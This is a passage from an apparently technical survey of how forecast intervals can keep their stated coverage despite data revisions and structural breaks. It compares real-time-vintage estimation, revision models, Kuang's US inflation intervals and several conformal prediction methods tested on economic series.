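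With the repair, coverage was closer to nominal for 20 series at the 50 percent level, 21 at the 75 percent level and 18 at the 90 percent level. The table shows coverage of 90 percent intervals for some of the series.

| Series | Revisions | Conventional, percent | Real-time-vintage, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP price index | Noise | 79 | 90 |
| Consumer spending on durable goods | Noise | 74 | 83 |
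| Wages and salaries | News | 98 | 90 |
| Personal interest income | News | 93 | 78 |
| Real GDP | Mixed | 93 | 86 |
| Unemployment rate | Unclear | 71 | 79 |

With 58 independent forecasts, the standard error of a coverage rate is about 4 percentage points, so the GDP results are compatible with correct coverage under either method. For unemployment, both methods produced intervals that contained too few of the outcomes. Revisions to unemployment are small, and the sample includes the 2008–09 recession, so factors other than revisions probably contributed.

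Average coverage across the 25 series was similar for the two methods, at 86 percent for the conventional intervals and 87 percent for the repaired ones. The conventional intervals covered too little for the noise series and too much for the news series, and these errors partly offset each other in the average. The repair raised average coverage from 83 to 87 percent for the noise series and lowered it from 92 to 87 percent for the news series, which is slightly further from nominal. The remaining shortfall is about what estimation error alone would cause, since coverage in the simulation without revisions was 88 percent with 50 observations.

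Before the repair, the unconditional coverage test rejected correct coverage for nine of the 25 series at each of the three levels. After the repair, it did so for three series at each of the 50 and 75 percent levels and two at the 90 percent level. Chance alone would produce about one rejection per level. Neither method did consistently better on the independence test, which is unsurprising because both assume a constant error variance.

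For most series, the central forecasts were about equally accurate with and without the repair. For output growth, the repair reduced the root mean squared error by 5 percent, one of the larger gains. Most of the benefit therefore came from better interval widths, as in the worked example.

### When the target is the revised figure

Some forecasts, such as the Bank of England's GDP fan chart, are for revised figures rather than first releases. Forecasters can use real-time-vintage estimation for these if they replace each past outcome with a later release and leave the predictors unchanged. They then lose the most recent quarters from the sample, because the later releases for those quarters do not exist yet.

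Clements first used the third quarterly estimate as both the target and the outcome in the regression. Coverage was closer to nominal than with the conventional method for 18, 22 and 16 of the 25 series at the 50, 75 and 90 percent levels, respectively. However, the two methods performed similarly in the formal coverage tests.

With fully revised data as the target, the counts fell to 14, 12 and 11 out of 25, no better than chance. Clements still fitted the models to third estimates, because fitting them to fully revised outcomes would have meant dropping the last three and a half years of data before every forecast. There was also less under-coverage to correct, as conventional intervals for the revised figure already cover 88 or 89 percent of outcomes in the worked example.

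The repair can worsen under-coverage when the sample is very short. In the simulation with large noise revisions and 15 observations, intervals for a revised figure covered 66 percent of outcomes with the repair and 81 percent without it. With 50 observations, both covered 88 percent.

### Modelling the revisions themselves

A forecaster can also estimate how the latest figures will be revised and start the forecast from the revised estimates. Clements and Galvão built a model that does this for the United States and the United Kingdom in *Density forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressive models under macroeconomic data uncertainty*, extending earlier work by Kishor and Koenig. The model is a Bayesian VAR for GDP growth, inflation in the GDP price index, unemployment and a short-term interest rate.

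In the model, the true figure is the eighth quarterly release, published about two years after the first. One set of equations describes how the true figures depend on their own past, and another describes the revisions to GDP growth and inflation. The errors in the two sets may be correlated, which allows revisions to reflect new information ("news"). A statistical filter combines the equations with the published data to estimate true figures for the quarters still open to revision. The forecast starts from these estimates, and the model gives separate forecast densities for the first and eighth releases. Shocks to the economy and to the revisions both have stochastic volatility.

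Clements and Galvão compared these forecasts with those from the same kind of VAR, also with stochastic volatility, fitted to the latest vintage. The comparison covers 68 US forecast dates from 2000 to 2017 and 50 UK dates from 2004 to 2017. The table shows the revision model's average gain in the logarithm of the density at the outcome. A gain of 0.10 means that the revision model gave the outcome about 10 percent more density. Gains in bold are statistically significant at the 10 percent level.

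| Forecast | Gain, first release | Gain, eighth release |
|---|---|---|
| US GDP growth, one quarter ahead | **0.10** | 0.03 |
| US GDP growth, one year ahead | −0.02 | **0.05** |
| US inflation, one quarter ahead | **0.11** | **0.12** |
| US inflation, one year ahead | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| UK GDP growth, one quarter ahead | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| UK GDP growth, one year ahead | **1.57** | **1.94** |
| UK inflation, one quarter ahead | 0.07 | −0.07 |
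| UK inflation, one year ahead | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The gains for UK growth one year ahead are very large but only just significant. The conventional model's average score for these forecasts was very poor, which suggests that a few outcomes, probably from 2008–09, fell far into the tails of its densities. Like the fit of the outlier models in the pandemic, such gains are little evidence of coverage at the 90 percent level, and Clements and Galvão report no coverage rates.

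Real-time-vintage estimation did not significantly improve the densities of models with stochastic volatility. In models with constant volatility, it improved the US densities for the first release of GDP growth one quarter ahead by 0.10. A likely reason for the difference is that stochastic volatility already corrects part of the same problem, because it bases the interval width mainly on the latest quarters, which have been revised the least. In a simulation with constant true volatility, adding stochastic volatility to the conventional model still improved year-ahead forecasts of the first release more often than not, though it made one-quarter-ahead forecasts worse.

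### If revisions change in a crisis

Real-time-vintage estimation gives the right width only if the series and its revisions are stationary, meaning their averages, variances and correlations stay the same over time. Revisions have not been that stable. Clements and Galvão found that over five-year windows, revisions to UK inflation tended to grow while those to US inflation shrank. The choice of vintage mattered most in turbulent years. From 2009 to 2011, using real-time vintages instead of the latest vintage almost halved the error variance for UK inflation, which would make an interval nearly 30 percent narrower.

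The table uses the worked example with noise revisions to show how a crisis could affect the coverage of 90 percent intervals for the first release when the forecaster still uses pre-crisis estimates.

| Change in the crisis | Conventional, percent | Real-time-vintage, percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 90 |
| Measurement errors twice as large | 62 | 75 |
| Ordinary shocks ten times as large | 13 | 16 |

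Allowing for data revisions still improves coverage when measurement errors double, but coverage remains well below nominal. When the economy's own shocks grow tenfold, the adjustment makes almost no difference. Handling misses as large as those of spring 2020 therefore requires the volatility methods described earlier, and allowing for revisions can only supplement them.

The repair can worsen coverage if the type of revision changes. Suppose revisions have always been news and the forecaster has narrowed the interval accordingly. If a crisis then brings measurement errors of the same size instead, the repaired interval covers 83 percent of first releases, compared with 89 percent for the conventional one. Such a change is plausible because lockdowns disrupted the surveys behind many official figures.

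The explicit revision model can adapt because it lets the size of revisions vary. But the full revision to a crisis quarter is known only after about two years, and some of the large UK revisions to 2020 GDP took longer. In their 2019 survey, Clements and Galvão warned that such models may lose their advantage if the revision process changes, and that simpler models may adapt better.

Neither test sample reaches the pandemic. Kuang (2026) later simulated a related method in *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data*. Coverage of the method's 90 percent intervals fell from 89 to 83 percent when older revisions followed a different pattern from current ones. The intervals widened, but the older revisions pulled their centres away from the outcomes.

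## Predicting the revised figure: US inflation, 2022–25

Real-time-vintage estimation comes with its own forecasting model. Many institutions already have a forecast of the next official figure and want to know how far the revised figure could be from it. Kuang starts from such a forecast and splits the gap into two parts:

later figure = forecast + initial error + revision

The initial error is the first release minus the forecast, and the revision is the later figure minus the first release. If the forecast is 2.0, the first release 2.3 and the later figure 2.2, the initial error is 0.3 and the revision is −0.1.

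The forecaster could build an interval directly from past totals of forecast error and revision. But a total exists only for months that have both a forecast on record and a completed revision, so the separate records of errors and revisions are longer and more up to date. To combine the separate records, the forecaster has to know how errors and revisions are correlated. If each has a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 1 when the correlation is −0.5, 1.41 when it is zero, and 1.73 when it is 0.5.

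### A change in inflation

Kuang tested the method on the US consumer price index (CPI) and on the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles. Both come in a headline version and a core version without food and energy. The quantity to forecast is the change in inflation between two successive three-month periods:

100 × [(Pₜ/Pₜ₋₃)⁴ − (Pₜ₋₃/Pₜ₋₆)⁴]

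Here P is the seasonally adjusted price index, and the fourth power turns three-month growth into an annual rate. If prices rise by 1.0 percent in one three-month period and 0.5 percent in the next, annualised inflation falls from 4.1 to 2.0 percent, a change of −2.0 percentage points.

The change in inflation is very sensitive to small errors in the price level. If the latest price level is 0.1 percent too high, the change is 0.4 percentage points too high. An error of the same size in the level three months earlier has twice the effect, because that level enters both growth rates.

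The forecasts come from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's monthly inflation nowcasts. For the CPI, the revised figure is the one published with the following February's seasonal adjustment update. For the PCE index, it comes from BEA's annual update the following year.

### From possible first releases to an interval

For June 2025, the forecast for core PCE inflation was a change of −1.56 points, a clear slowdown. Kuang had 62 past initial errors, and adding each one to the forecast gives 62 possible values for the first release. An error of 0.5, for example, gives −1.06.

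The next step is to regress past revisions on past first releases and the calendar month, here using 270 months of data. For each possible first release, the regression gives a distribution for the revision, and so for the later figure. The density forecast is the average of the 62 distributions, and its 90 percent interval ran from −2.31 to −0.16.

The regression also moves the centre of the interval. For core PCE, the coefficient on the first release was typically about −0.14, so revisions tended to partly reverse an unusual first release, as noise revisions do. A first release of −1.56 would imply an upward revision of about 0.2 points on top of the usual revision for that month. The midpoint of the interval was −1.23, a third of a point above the forecast.

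That was not enough, because the later figure was 0.12. Core inflation had sped up slightly.

### Why revisions without a forecast help

The regression needs only a first release and a later figure for each month, so it can use months with no recorded forecast. This makes a large difference for the PCE index, whose revision records go back to July 2000, while its forecast errors start in September 2013 and have many gaps. The table shows the median number of records available when a forecast was made.

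| Index | Initial errors | Revisions | Complete pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI | 124 | 132 | 113 |
| PCE | 53 | 258 | 49 |

The regression has 13 coefficients, including one for each calendar month except January. With 49 pairs, it has about four observations per calendar month, compared with more than 20 when it uses all 258 revisions.

Kuang fitted the regression once with the shorter records and once with the longer ones, leaving the forecast and the error record unchanged. The longer records improved the average interval score for all four series. The gains were small for the CPI, where the two sets of records are almost the same. The score fell from 4.05 to 3.01 for headline PCE and from 5.03 to 2.67 for core PCE. The core PCE intervals covered 18 of 21 outcomes, up from 14.

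Most of the PCE gain from longer records came from better-placed intervals and from avoiding a few large misses. The shorter records scored better in 15 of 21 months for headline PCE and 12 of 21 for core PCE, but the longer records still scored better on average with any one of the four years left out.

Treating errors and revisions separately also lets the interval react sooner at the start of a crisis. The newest initial error is typically six months more recent than the newest complete pair for the CPI, and 12 months more recent for the PCE index. A forecaster who relies on complete pairs cannot use a large forecast error until that month's revision is published. In simulations where only the initial errors became larger, publishing revisions without delay improved the interval scores of methods based on pairs by 0.26 to 1.60 points. Doing so made almost no difference to methods that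 used all the initial errors, because they already had the recent ones.

### The test on 134 outcomes

The test covers months from 2022 to 2025, with 46 outcomes for each CPI series and 21 for each PCE series. The CPI series are missing two months of 2025. BLS did not produce its full set of price data for October 2025, according to BEA (2026), which announced that it would fill the gaps with averages of September and November. Later PCE figures exist for all 48 months, but for 27 of them Kuang lacked a consistent vintage from which to reconstruct the forecast.

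The method weights the initial errors either equally or by recency, with recency weights halving for every 12 months of age. The table compares its results for 90 percent intervals with those of other methods. The first two rows show the method described above, and the third uses past totals of error and revision. The last two show a joint revision model with stochastic volatility, based on Clements and Galvão's model, and Clements's real-time-vintage estimation.

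| Method | Covered, of 134 | Average width, points | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision regression on first releases, equal weights | 118 | 2.32 | 3.37 |
| Revision regression on first releases, recency weights | 124 | 2.65 | 3.38 |
| Past total errors | 113 | 2.16 | 3.52 |
| Joint revision model | 124 | 4.01 | 4.64 |
| Real-time-vintage estimation | 117 | 3.66 | 4.85 |

With recency weights, the new method covered as many outcomes as the joint revision model, with intervals 34 percent narrower. A version that allows the first release to have a nonlinear effect had the same coverage, with intervals 36 percent narrower. Both versions had interval scores 27 to 28 percent below the joint model's.

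Much of this advantage probably comes from the nowcast. The joint model makes its own forecasts without the Cleveland nowcast, so it has less information about the month in question. The intervals from past total errors use the nowcast but no extra revision records, and their score is 24 percent below the joint model's. The new method's score is only about 4 percent lower than that of those intervals, though it covers five to 11 more outcomes.

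The same caution applies to core PCE, where the new method and real-time-vintage estimation differ most. With equal weights, the new method covered 18 of 21 outcomes, while real-time-vintage estimation covered 12. The real-time-vintage intervals were slightly wider, at 2.34 points compared with 2.14, so they missed more often because of their location, not their width. Real-time-vintage estimation predicted the revised figure from two earlier values of the series and did not use the nowcast. The joint model covered 19 of the 21 outcomes with much wider intervals.

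A calibrated forecaster would cover 18 or fewer of 21 independent outcomes about one time in three, so the result for core PCE is compatible with correct coverage. The full set of 134 outcomes also contains less information than 134 independent outcomes would. They come from only 46 months, and each change in inflation spans six months of prices, so neighbouring outcomes share most of their data. Headline and core inflation are computed from mostly the same prices, and each annual update revises many months at once.

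### Low coverage in 2022

The totals conceal a weak first year. The table shows how many outcomes the 90 percent intervals covered in each year.

| Method | 2022, of 36 | 2023, of 36 | 2024, of 36 | 2025, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision regression, equal weights | 27 | 33 | 33 | 25 |
| Revision regression, recency weights | 30 | 35 | 34 | 25 |
| Joint revision model | 33 | 34 | 34 | 23 |
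| Real-time-vintage estimation | 26 | 35 | 33 | 23 |

With past errors weighted equally, coverage was 75 percent in 2022 and 93 percent over the next three years. All six misses of more than half a point occurred in 2022, when headline inflation peaked. The average interval that year was 2.2 points wide, slightly narrower than in any later year, because the few recent errors had little effect alongside about a hundred older ones.

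With recency weights, the intervals widened to 2.9 points in 2022 and narrowed again by 2024. The gain in coverage was limited, and the score for the whole period stayed the same because the larger penalty for width roughly offset the smaller penalty for misses.

The test excludes 2020 and the first year of the inflation surge. The intervals for 2022 could use errors and revisions from 2020, which are in the historical records, but no interval was tested against a shock as sudden as the first lockdowns. The closest the test comes to a crisis is therefore 2022, and coverage for that year is based on 12 months of CPI data and six of PCE data.

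### Intervals for any relationship between error and revision

The regression assumes that revisions still depend on first releases as they did in the past, but this relationship can change. Noise revisions tend to offset the initial error, but if the first release captures only part of an economic surprise, the revision adds to that error.

Kuang therefore also built intervals that allow for every possible relationship between errors and revisions. Suppose both are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum can exceed 3.92 only if at least one of them exceeds 1.96. Each does so with a probability of 2.5 percent, so the chance that the sum exceeds 3.92 is at most 5 percent, however the two are related. The same holds for the lower tail, so an interval of ±3.92 covers at least 90 percent of outcomes.

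The next table shows what happens in this example when the correlation changes from −0.1 to 0.8.

| Interval assumes | Half-width | Coverage before, percent | Coverage after, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old correlation | 2.21 | 90 | 76 |
| No correlation | 2.33 | 92 | 78 |
| Nothing about the relationship | 3.92 | 99.7 | 96 |

The argument also works for recorded errors and revisions. The forecast for June 2025 was −1.56, so core inflation could fail to slow only if the initial error and the revision added up to at least 1.56. That required an error above 0.82 or a revision of at least 0.74. Of the 62 errors on record, 3 (4.8 percent) exceeded 0.82, and 10 of the 270 revisions (3.7 percent) were at least 0.74. Adding these shares gives a probability of at most 8.5 percent for no slowdown, and therefore at least 91.5 percent for a slowdown.

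Treating errors and revisions as independent would have given a 98.4 percent probability of a slowdown. A forecaster who required 95 percent confidence would then have announced a slowdown, which the later figure contradicted. Using the lower bound of 91.5 percent, the same forecaster would not have announced a slowdown. A forecaster who required only 90 percent would have wrongly announced one in either case.

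Only one of the ten large revisions came from the 55 months that had a matching forecast. Using the longer record, which includes months without one, raised the estimated risk of a large revision from 1.8 to 3.7 percent.

For June 2025, the 90 percent interval that allows for any relationship ran from −3.27 to 0.34 and contained the outcome. The intervals from the joint revision model and from real-time-vintage estimation both had upper limits below zero and missed the outcome.

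Over the whole test, these wider intervals covered 131 of 134 outcomes with equal weights and 132 with recency weights. In 2022, with equal weights, they covered 33 of 36. They averaged 4.5 to 4.7 points in width, wider than the joint model's intervals, but their interval scores of 4.62 and 4.76 were about the same. Using the bound also means missing some correct announcements. For core CPI with equal weights, assuming independence supported 11 announcements of a slowdown at 95 percent confidence, all of them correct, while the bound supported only five.

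Nearly all the extra coverage came from the intervals' greater width. When Kuang widened the intervals that assume independence to the width of the others, keeping their midpoints fixed, coverage was identical for both PCE series and almost identical for the CPI.

The guarantee protects only against misjudging the relationship between errors and revisions, so the distribution of each must be correct. A crisis that makes errors larger would therefore still cause under-coverage. If both standard deviations double in the example above and the correlation is 0.8, the ±3.92 interval covers about 70 percent of outcomes. In one of Kuang's simulations, errors and revisions became more volatile and their correlation changed sign partway through. Coverage over the whole period, including the months before the change, was 82 to 86 percent.

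### When old revisions are a poor guide

The longer records help only if old revisions depended on first releases in the same way as current ones. Kuang's simulation from the previous section tests this assumption with 50 to 61 recent pairs, to which the forecaster can add 200 older revisions. The older revisions follow the current pattern in one version and are one percentage point higher on average in the other, a difference of two standard deviations of their random part.

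| Records used | Coverage of 90 percent intervals, percent | Width, points | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pairs only | 89 | 3.11 | 4.01 |
| With older revisions, same pattern | 89 | 2.98 | 3.86 |
| With older revisions, shifted pattern | 83 | 3.30 | 5.02 |

In the shifted version, older revisions make up about four fifths of the sample and move the centre of the forecast by 0.8 points. The outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.9 around the best possible forecast, so d in the coverage formula is about 0.9. With the wider intervals, the formula gives 82 percent coverage, close to the simulated result. The intervals widen because the regression treats the gap between old and recent revisions as random variation.

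Adding the older records improves the score by 0.15 if the pattern is stable and worsens it by 1.01 if it has shifted this much, so a forecaster should add them only if the chance of such a shift is below about 13 percent. Smaller shifts do less damage because the squared error of the central forecast grows with the square of the shift, but the older records still make that forecast worse once the shift exceeds roughly 0.3 points.

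The inflation data show some signs of change. A regression's predictions of core CPI revisions were off by an average of 0.18 points before 2020 and 0.29 after 2021. For headline PCE, the average error was 0.55 points in the months without a matching forecast, most of them older, and 0.41 in the others. Still, predictions of PCE revisions in the test period were more accurate when based on the longer records. For the headline index, the average error was 0.43 points with the longer records and 0.54 with the shorter ones.

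Changes in official methods can also make old revisions less relevant. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) lists new price measures for investment advice, legal services and software. For legal services, BEA had been using unpublished CPI figures that had recently moved erratically. This update supplies the later PCE figures for 2025, which account for only three of the 21 outcomes in each PCE series. Earlier annual updates also changed methods, so the old revisions reflect some changes of this kind, but they contain no information about the effect of the 2026 changes.

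## Recalibrating intervals from their own misses: 48 economic series

Giving recent errors more weight raised coverage in Kuang's inflation test, but not by enough in the year inflation peaked. Conformal prediction provides a theory for such adjustments. It sets an interval's width by ranking past errors, and newer versions also change the width after each outcome, depending on whether the interval contained it. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (Oancea, 2026) compared seven conformal methods on 48 economic and financial series. The methods that adjusted to their own misses came much closer to nominal coverage than the basic method, but mostly had wider intervals.

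### The rank formula and its guarantee

Split conformal prediction, the basic version, can add an interval to any forecast. The forecaster fits a model to one part of the data, uses it to forecast another part, and ranks the n absolute errors from smallest to largest. For an intended miss rate α, the half-width of the interval is the error with rank

k = ⌈(1 − α) × (n + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 40 errors and α = 0.10, the product is 36.9, so the half-width is the 37th smallest error. With fewer than nine errors, the formula asks for a rank that does not exist, and the interval has to be unbounded.

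Coverage is at least 90 percent if the old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The new error then has a probability of 37/41, or 90.2 percent, of being among the lowest 37 of the 41, by the same counting argument as for the IMF forecasts. This holds even if the errors are not normal or the model is wrong, since a poor model only makes the interval wider.

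This guarantee holds on average over all the error records the forecaster might have had. About one in eight records of 40 independent errors gives true coverage below 85 percent.

A structural break violates exchangeability. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for 40 quarters and 2 in the next. Swapping the new error with an old one changes the joint distribution, because it moves the larger spread to a different quarter. The new error is more likely than the others to be among the largest, so coverage falls to about 60 percent. Lasting regimes cause a similar problem. Errors in a recession resemble those from earlier recessions more than those from expansions, so an interval based on errors from both can be too narrow in every recession.

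Correlation between neighbouring errors also violates exchangeability, but it usually does less harm. *Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) sets a limit on how much coverage can be lost to it when the series is stationary. If errors more than three quarters apart are independent and the forecasting model is fixed in advance, the loss is at most 3/41, or about 7 percentage points, with 40 past errors, and at most 1.5 points with 200. A longer record therefore helps against this correlation, but after a break it mostly adds errors from the pre-break distribution.

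### Weighting past errors by relevance

A forecaster who suspects a break can give less weight to errors from before it, or discard them if its date is known. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows how much coverage such weights can preserve.

Each past error gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the coming error gets a weight of 1. Each weight is divided by the total to give a share. The forecaster adds up the shares of the past errors, starting with the smallest error, and stops when the sum reaches 0.90. The error at that point is the interval's half-width. The sum leaves out the coming error's share because the size of that error is unknown. If the past errors' shares add up to less than 0.90, the interval is unbounded.

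Suppose the weights fall by 5 percent for each quarter of age and the record contains 40 errors. The coming error then gets 5.7 percent of the total weight and the latest error gets 5.4 percent. If the latest error is the largest on record, the remaining shares add up to only 89 percent, so this one error sets the interval's width for the next five quarters. With equal weights, four crisis errors were needed to widen the interval.

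The weights must fall by less than 10 percent each quarter, however. Otherwise the coming error's share of the total weight exceeds 10 percent and every 90 percent interval is unbounded. Slow fading also leaves the interval wide after a long crisis. If the weights fall by 5 percent a quarter, for example, four crisis errors in a row would keep the interval at crisis width for more than seven years afterwards.

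Barber and colleagues' lower limit on coverage is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ).

Here sᵢ is past error i's share of the weight, and dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the errors changes when error i and the new error swap places. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the original and swapped distributions give to the same event, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the errors are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the weights do not reduce coverage.

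After a complete break, dᵢ can be as high as 1 for every error from before the break. If the errors are independent, dᵢ is 0 for every error after the break. The possible loss is then the total share of the old errors, as the table shows for a record of 40 quarters.

| Quarters since the break | Largest possible loss with equal weights, points | Largest possible loss with weights falling 5 percent a quarter, points |
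|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88 | 74 |
| 8 | 78 | 58 |
| 20 | 49 | 25 |
| 30 | 24 | 9 |

Two years after the break, the formula with fading weights still allows coverage as low as 32 percent in the worst case. If the errors are normal and their standard deviation only doubles, the formula with equal weights guarantees 50 percent coverage immediately after the break, while actual coverage is about 60 percent.

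Barber and colleagues tested weighted intervals on 3,444 half-hourly observations of electricity transfers between two Australian states. Nominal 90 percent intervals covered 85.2 percent of outcomes with equal weights and 89.0 percent with weights that favoured recent data, but the weighted intervals were 7 percent wider. When the forecasting model also gave more weight to recent data, coverage was 89.3 percent and the intervals were 7 percent narrower than the original equal-weight ones, so improving the central forecast restored coverage without widening the intervals.

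The limit on the coverage loss assumes that the forecaster chooses the weights in advance. If the weights depend on the data, the distances must be conditional on the weights, and *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) points out that nobody can compute those distances from a single series. Weighting also cannot help if the new period is unlike any in the record. In April 2020, for example, a US forecaster had no earlier month with comparable errors to weight more heavily.

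### Changing the miss rate after each outcome

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, does not require the forecaster to judge which errors are relevant. It replaces the intended miss rate in the rank formula with a working miss rate a, and updates it after every outcome:

a′ = a + g × (0.10 − miss).

Here miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and g sets the step size. With g = 0.05, one miss lowers the working miss rate from 0.10 to 0.055, so the next interval is wider. Each hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits restore it to 0.10.

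After three misses in a row, the working miss rate is −0.035 and the interval is unbounded. With only 40 past errors, two misses are enough, because at a working rate of 0.01 the half-width would have to be the 41st smallest error. The interval can therefore widen abruptly. Suppose ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a crisis brings errors of size 8, as in the earlier comparison of ranked and squared errors. After the first miss, the half-width is the 39th smallest error, typically about 2.4, which is still far too small. After the second, the interval is unbounded for three quarters.

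A smaller g makes the changes gentler but slower. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 for daily stock-market volatility, where they had 1,250 past errors to rank. For US inflation up to 2025, *Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that a related method, which adjusts the width directly, tended to overcorrect, with intervals that alternated between covering too little and being too wide.

Over a long enough period, the average miss rate approaches 10 percent whatever the data. Oancea gives the largest possible gap between the miss rate and 10 percent after T outcomes as (1 + 2g)/(gT). With g = 0.05, the gap after 40 quarters could be as large as 0.55, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 65 percent. Gibbs and Candès's slightly tighter bound is 0.475, hardly more useful. Oancea's bound falls to 0.05 only after 440 quarters, or 110 years.

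The formula allows for any starting value and for errors in both directions, so a forecaster who starts at 0.10 has better protection against under-coverage than it implies. When the working miss rate is below zero, the interval is unbounded and cannot miss, so the rate never falls below −0.045. Over 40 quarters, that allows at most six misses, though some of the hits may come from unbounded intervals, which are useless to readers. The six misses can also be consecutive. After 30 hits in a row, the working miss rate is 0.25, and it takes six straight misses to push it below zero. If a crisis began at that point, the intervals could miss in each of its first six quarters, and average coverage over the 40 quarters would still be at least 85 percent.

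### Several speeds at once

Because no single step size suits every series, newer methods run several copies of the adaptive rule, called experts, and combine them. The fully adaptive method (FACI) gives each expert a different step size and puts more weight on those that have done well recently. The strongly adaptive method (SAOCP) starts a new expert every period and retires it after a set time. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method so that experts started after a shift, and so unaffected by earlier conditions, could take over quickly.

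Coverage alone is a poor target for such methods, because a method that gives an unbounded interval nine times in ten and an empty one the tenth time has exactly 90 percent coverage. SAOCP is therefore also designed to keep regret low over every stretch of time, where regret is the extra loss compared with the best fixed width chosen in hindsight. But low regret does not guarantee correct coverage. On the hourly and daily series from the M4 forecasting competition, Bhatnagar and colleagues' nominal 90 percent intervals covered about 86 to 88 percent of outcomes and were among the narrowest in the comparison.

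### Oancea's weighted method

Oancea combines weights with an adaptive miss rate. The weight of each past error is the product of four factors:

- how recent it is;
- how much conditions at the time resemble those of recent periods in general, as judged by a statistical classifier;
- how close the inputs to the forecast were to the current ones;
- how likely it is that the economy was in the same regime, according to a model that sorts past periods into three groups.

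The method also divides each error by the error size that a separate model predicted for that time, so an error of 2 points counts for less when the forecast was known to be unreliable. It sets the working miss rate by averaging several experts with different step sizes. Oancea acknowledges that the long-run guarantee for a single step size does not apply to this average.

Multiplying four factors can leave only a few past errors with much weight. When that happens, the method drops the factor for similar inputs. It did so for roughly half of the predictions in the shorter monthly series.

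### Coverage across the 48 series

The test covers annual inflation in the 27 EU countries and the euro area, 13 US series on the economy and energy, and seven daily financial series. All methods add nominal 90 percent intervals to the same one-step-ahead forecasts, which come from a machine-learning model built from decision trees. Oancea fitted this model once, on the earliest part of each series, and left it unchanged.

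The comparison also includes rolling conformal prediction, which ranks only recent errors, and conformal PID control, which adjusts the interval width using the latest misses and their running total. The score and width columns give each method's average rank among the seven, where 1 is the best interval score or the narrowest interval.

| Method | Average coverage, percent | Lowest coverage, percent | Series below 85 percent | Score rank | Width rank |
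|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oancea's weighted method | 89.0 | 80.7 | 10 | 3.10 | 5.60 |
| Adaptive, one step size | 88.4 | 79.5 | 12 | 4.38 | 5.52 |
| Fully adaptive (FACI) | 88.3 | 80.8 | 12 | 2.73 | 3.92 |
| Strongly adaptive (SAOCP) | 86.8 | 75.0 | 20 | 2.19 | 3.52 |
| Rolling | 84.1 | 65.5 | 24 | 5.52 | 3.44 |
| Conformal PID | 82.5 | 65.5 | 25 | 4.52 | 3.94 |
| Split conformal | 78.1 | 52.4 | 30 | 5.56 | 2.06 |

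Split conformal prediction did worst because it never updates its record of errors. For most of the inflation series, all of its errors dated from before 2019, when inflation was low. Adaptive conformal inference with one step size raised average coverage by 10 percentage points. Oancea's method added less than one point to that.

Chance explains only some of the remaining shortfalls. Most of the inflation series have 84 test months. With 84 independent forecasts, correct intervals would cover less than 85 percent of outcomes about 7 percent of the time. At that rate, three or four of the 48 series would fall below 85 percent, but ten did with Oancea's method and 20 with SAOCP. However, the 28 inflation series went through the same surge, so one shock could push many of them below 85 percent together.

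SAOCP had the best interval score on 32 series despite its low coverage. The interval score changes little when an interval is slightly too narrow. If errors are normal with a constant spread, lowering coverage from 90 to 87 percent worsens the expected score by about 1 percent. A method that widens and narrows its intervals at the right times can easily make up for that loss. At 75 percent coverage, SAOCP's lowest, the loss is about 16 percent.

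Oancea recommends the weighted method to institutions that publish a stated coverage level and expect others to check it. For one-step-ahead forecasts, FACI looks at least as attractive. Its average coverage was 0.7 points lower and its lowest coverage was nearly the same, while its intervals were usually narrower and its scores better. The two methods' deviations from nominal coverage did not differ significantly.

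The tests of interval scores on individual series mostly agree with the ranking. Before correction for multiple testing, Oancea's method scored significantly better than FACI on four series and significantly worse on 14. Against SAOCP, it was significantly better on two and worse on 15. The paper's appendix reports a different test, based on resampling, in which Oancea's method did better than each rival more often than it did worse. This result is hard to reconcile with the method's higher (worse) average score than SAOCP's on 39 of the 48 series.

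### A better forecast also raised coverage

The decision-tree model was a poor choice for an inflation surge. Such models predict from averages of the outcomes they were trained on, so they can hardly forecast inflation above the highest level in the training data. When inflation passed that level, the errors had a large mean as well as a larger spread.

Oancea repeated the comparison with four other forecasting models. A linear autoregression was the most accurate, with typical errors about half as large as those of the decision-tree model. Using it raised SAOCP's average coverage from 86 to 89 percent and the weighted method's from 89 to 90 percent. Much of SAOCP's apparent under-coverage therefore came from the underlying forecasts. SAOCP still had the best average score rank with the autoregression.

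### Germany and Romania in the surge

Oancea uses inflation in Germany and Romania to show how the weighted method and FACI reacted in 2021–23. Both methods were well calibrated before inflation surged. The weighted method then widened its intervals as soon as conditions stopped resembling those of earlier years, and narrowed them again once it had enough errors from the new regime. FACI widened its intervals only after misses had accumulated, and lost coverage in the meantime.

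This is the clearest evidence that the weights can shorten the delay, but it comes from charts of a single run for two countries. Widening the intervals earlier also did not necessarily improve the interval score. For Germany, the two methods' scores did not differ significantly over the whole test. For Italy, Spain and the euro area, FACI scored significantly better.

Across all 28 inflation series, the weighted method covered 87.7 percent of outcomes, which is about ten misses per series. The years 2021 to 2023 make up 36 of the 84 months. If coverage was 90 percent in the other months, it was about 85 percent in those years. Even if every miss fell in those years, coverage in them would have been about 71 percent, so the method avoided the sharp drop in coverage that intervals based only on 2015–19 errors would have had. These figures are for forecasts one month ahead, but the central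 banks' largest misses were in forecasts a year ahead.

### How much do the weights contribute?

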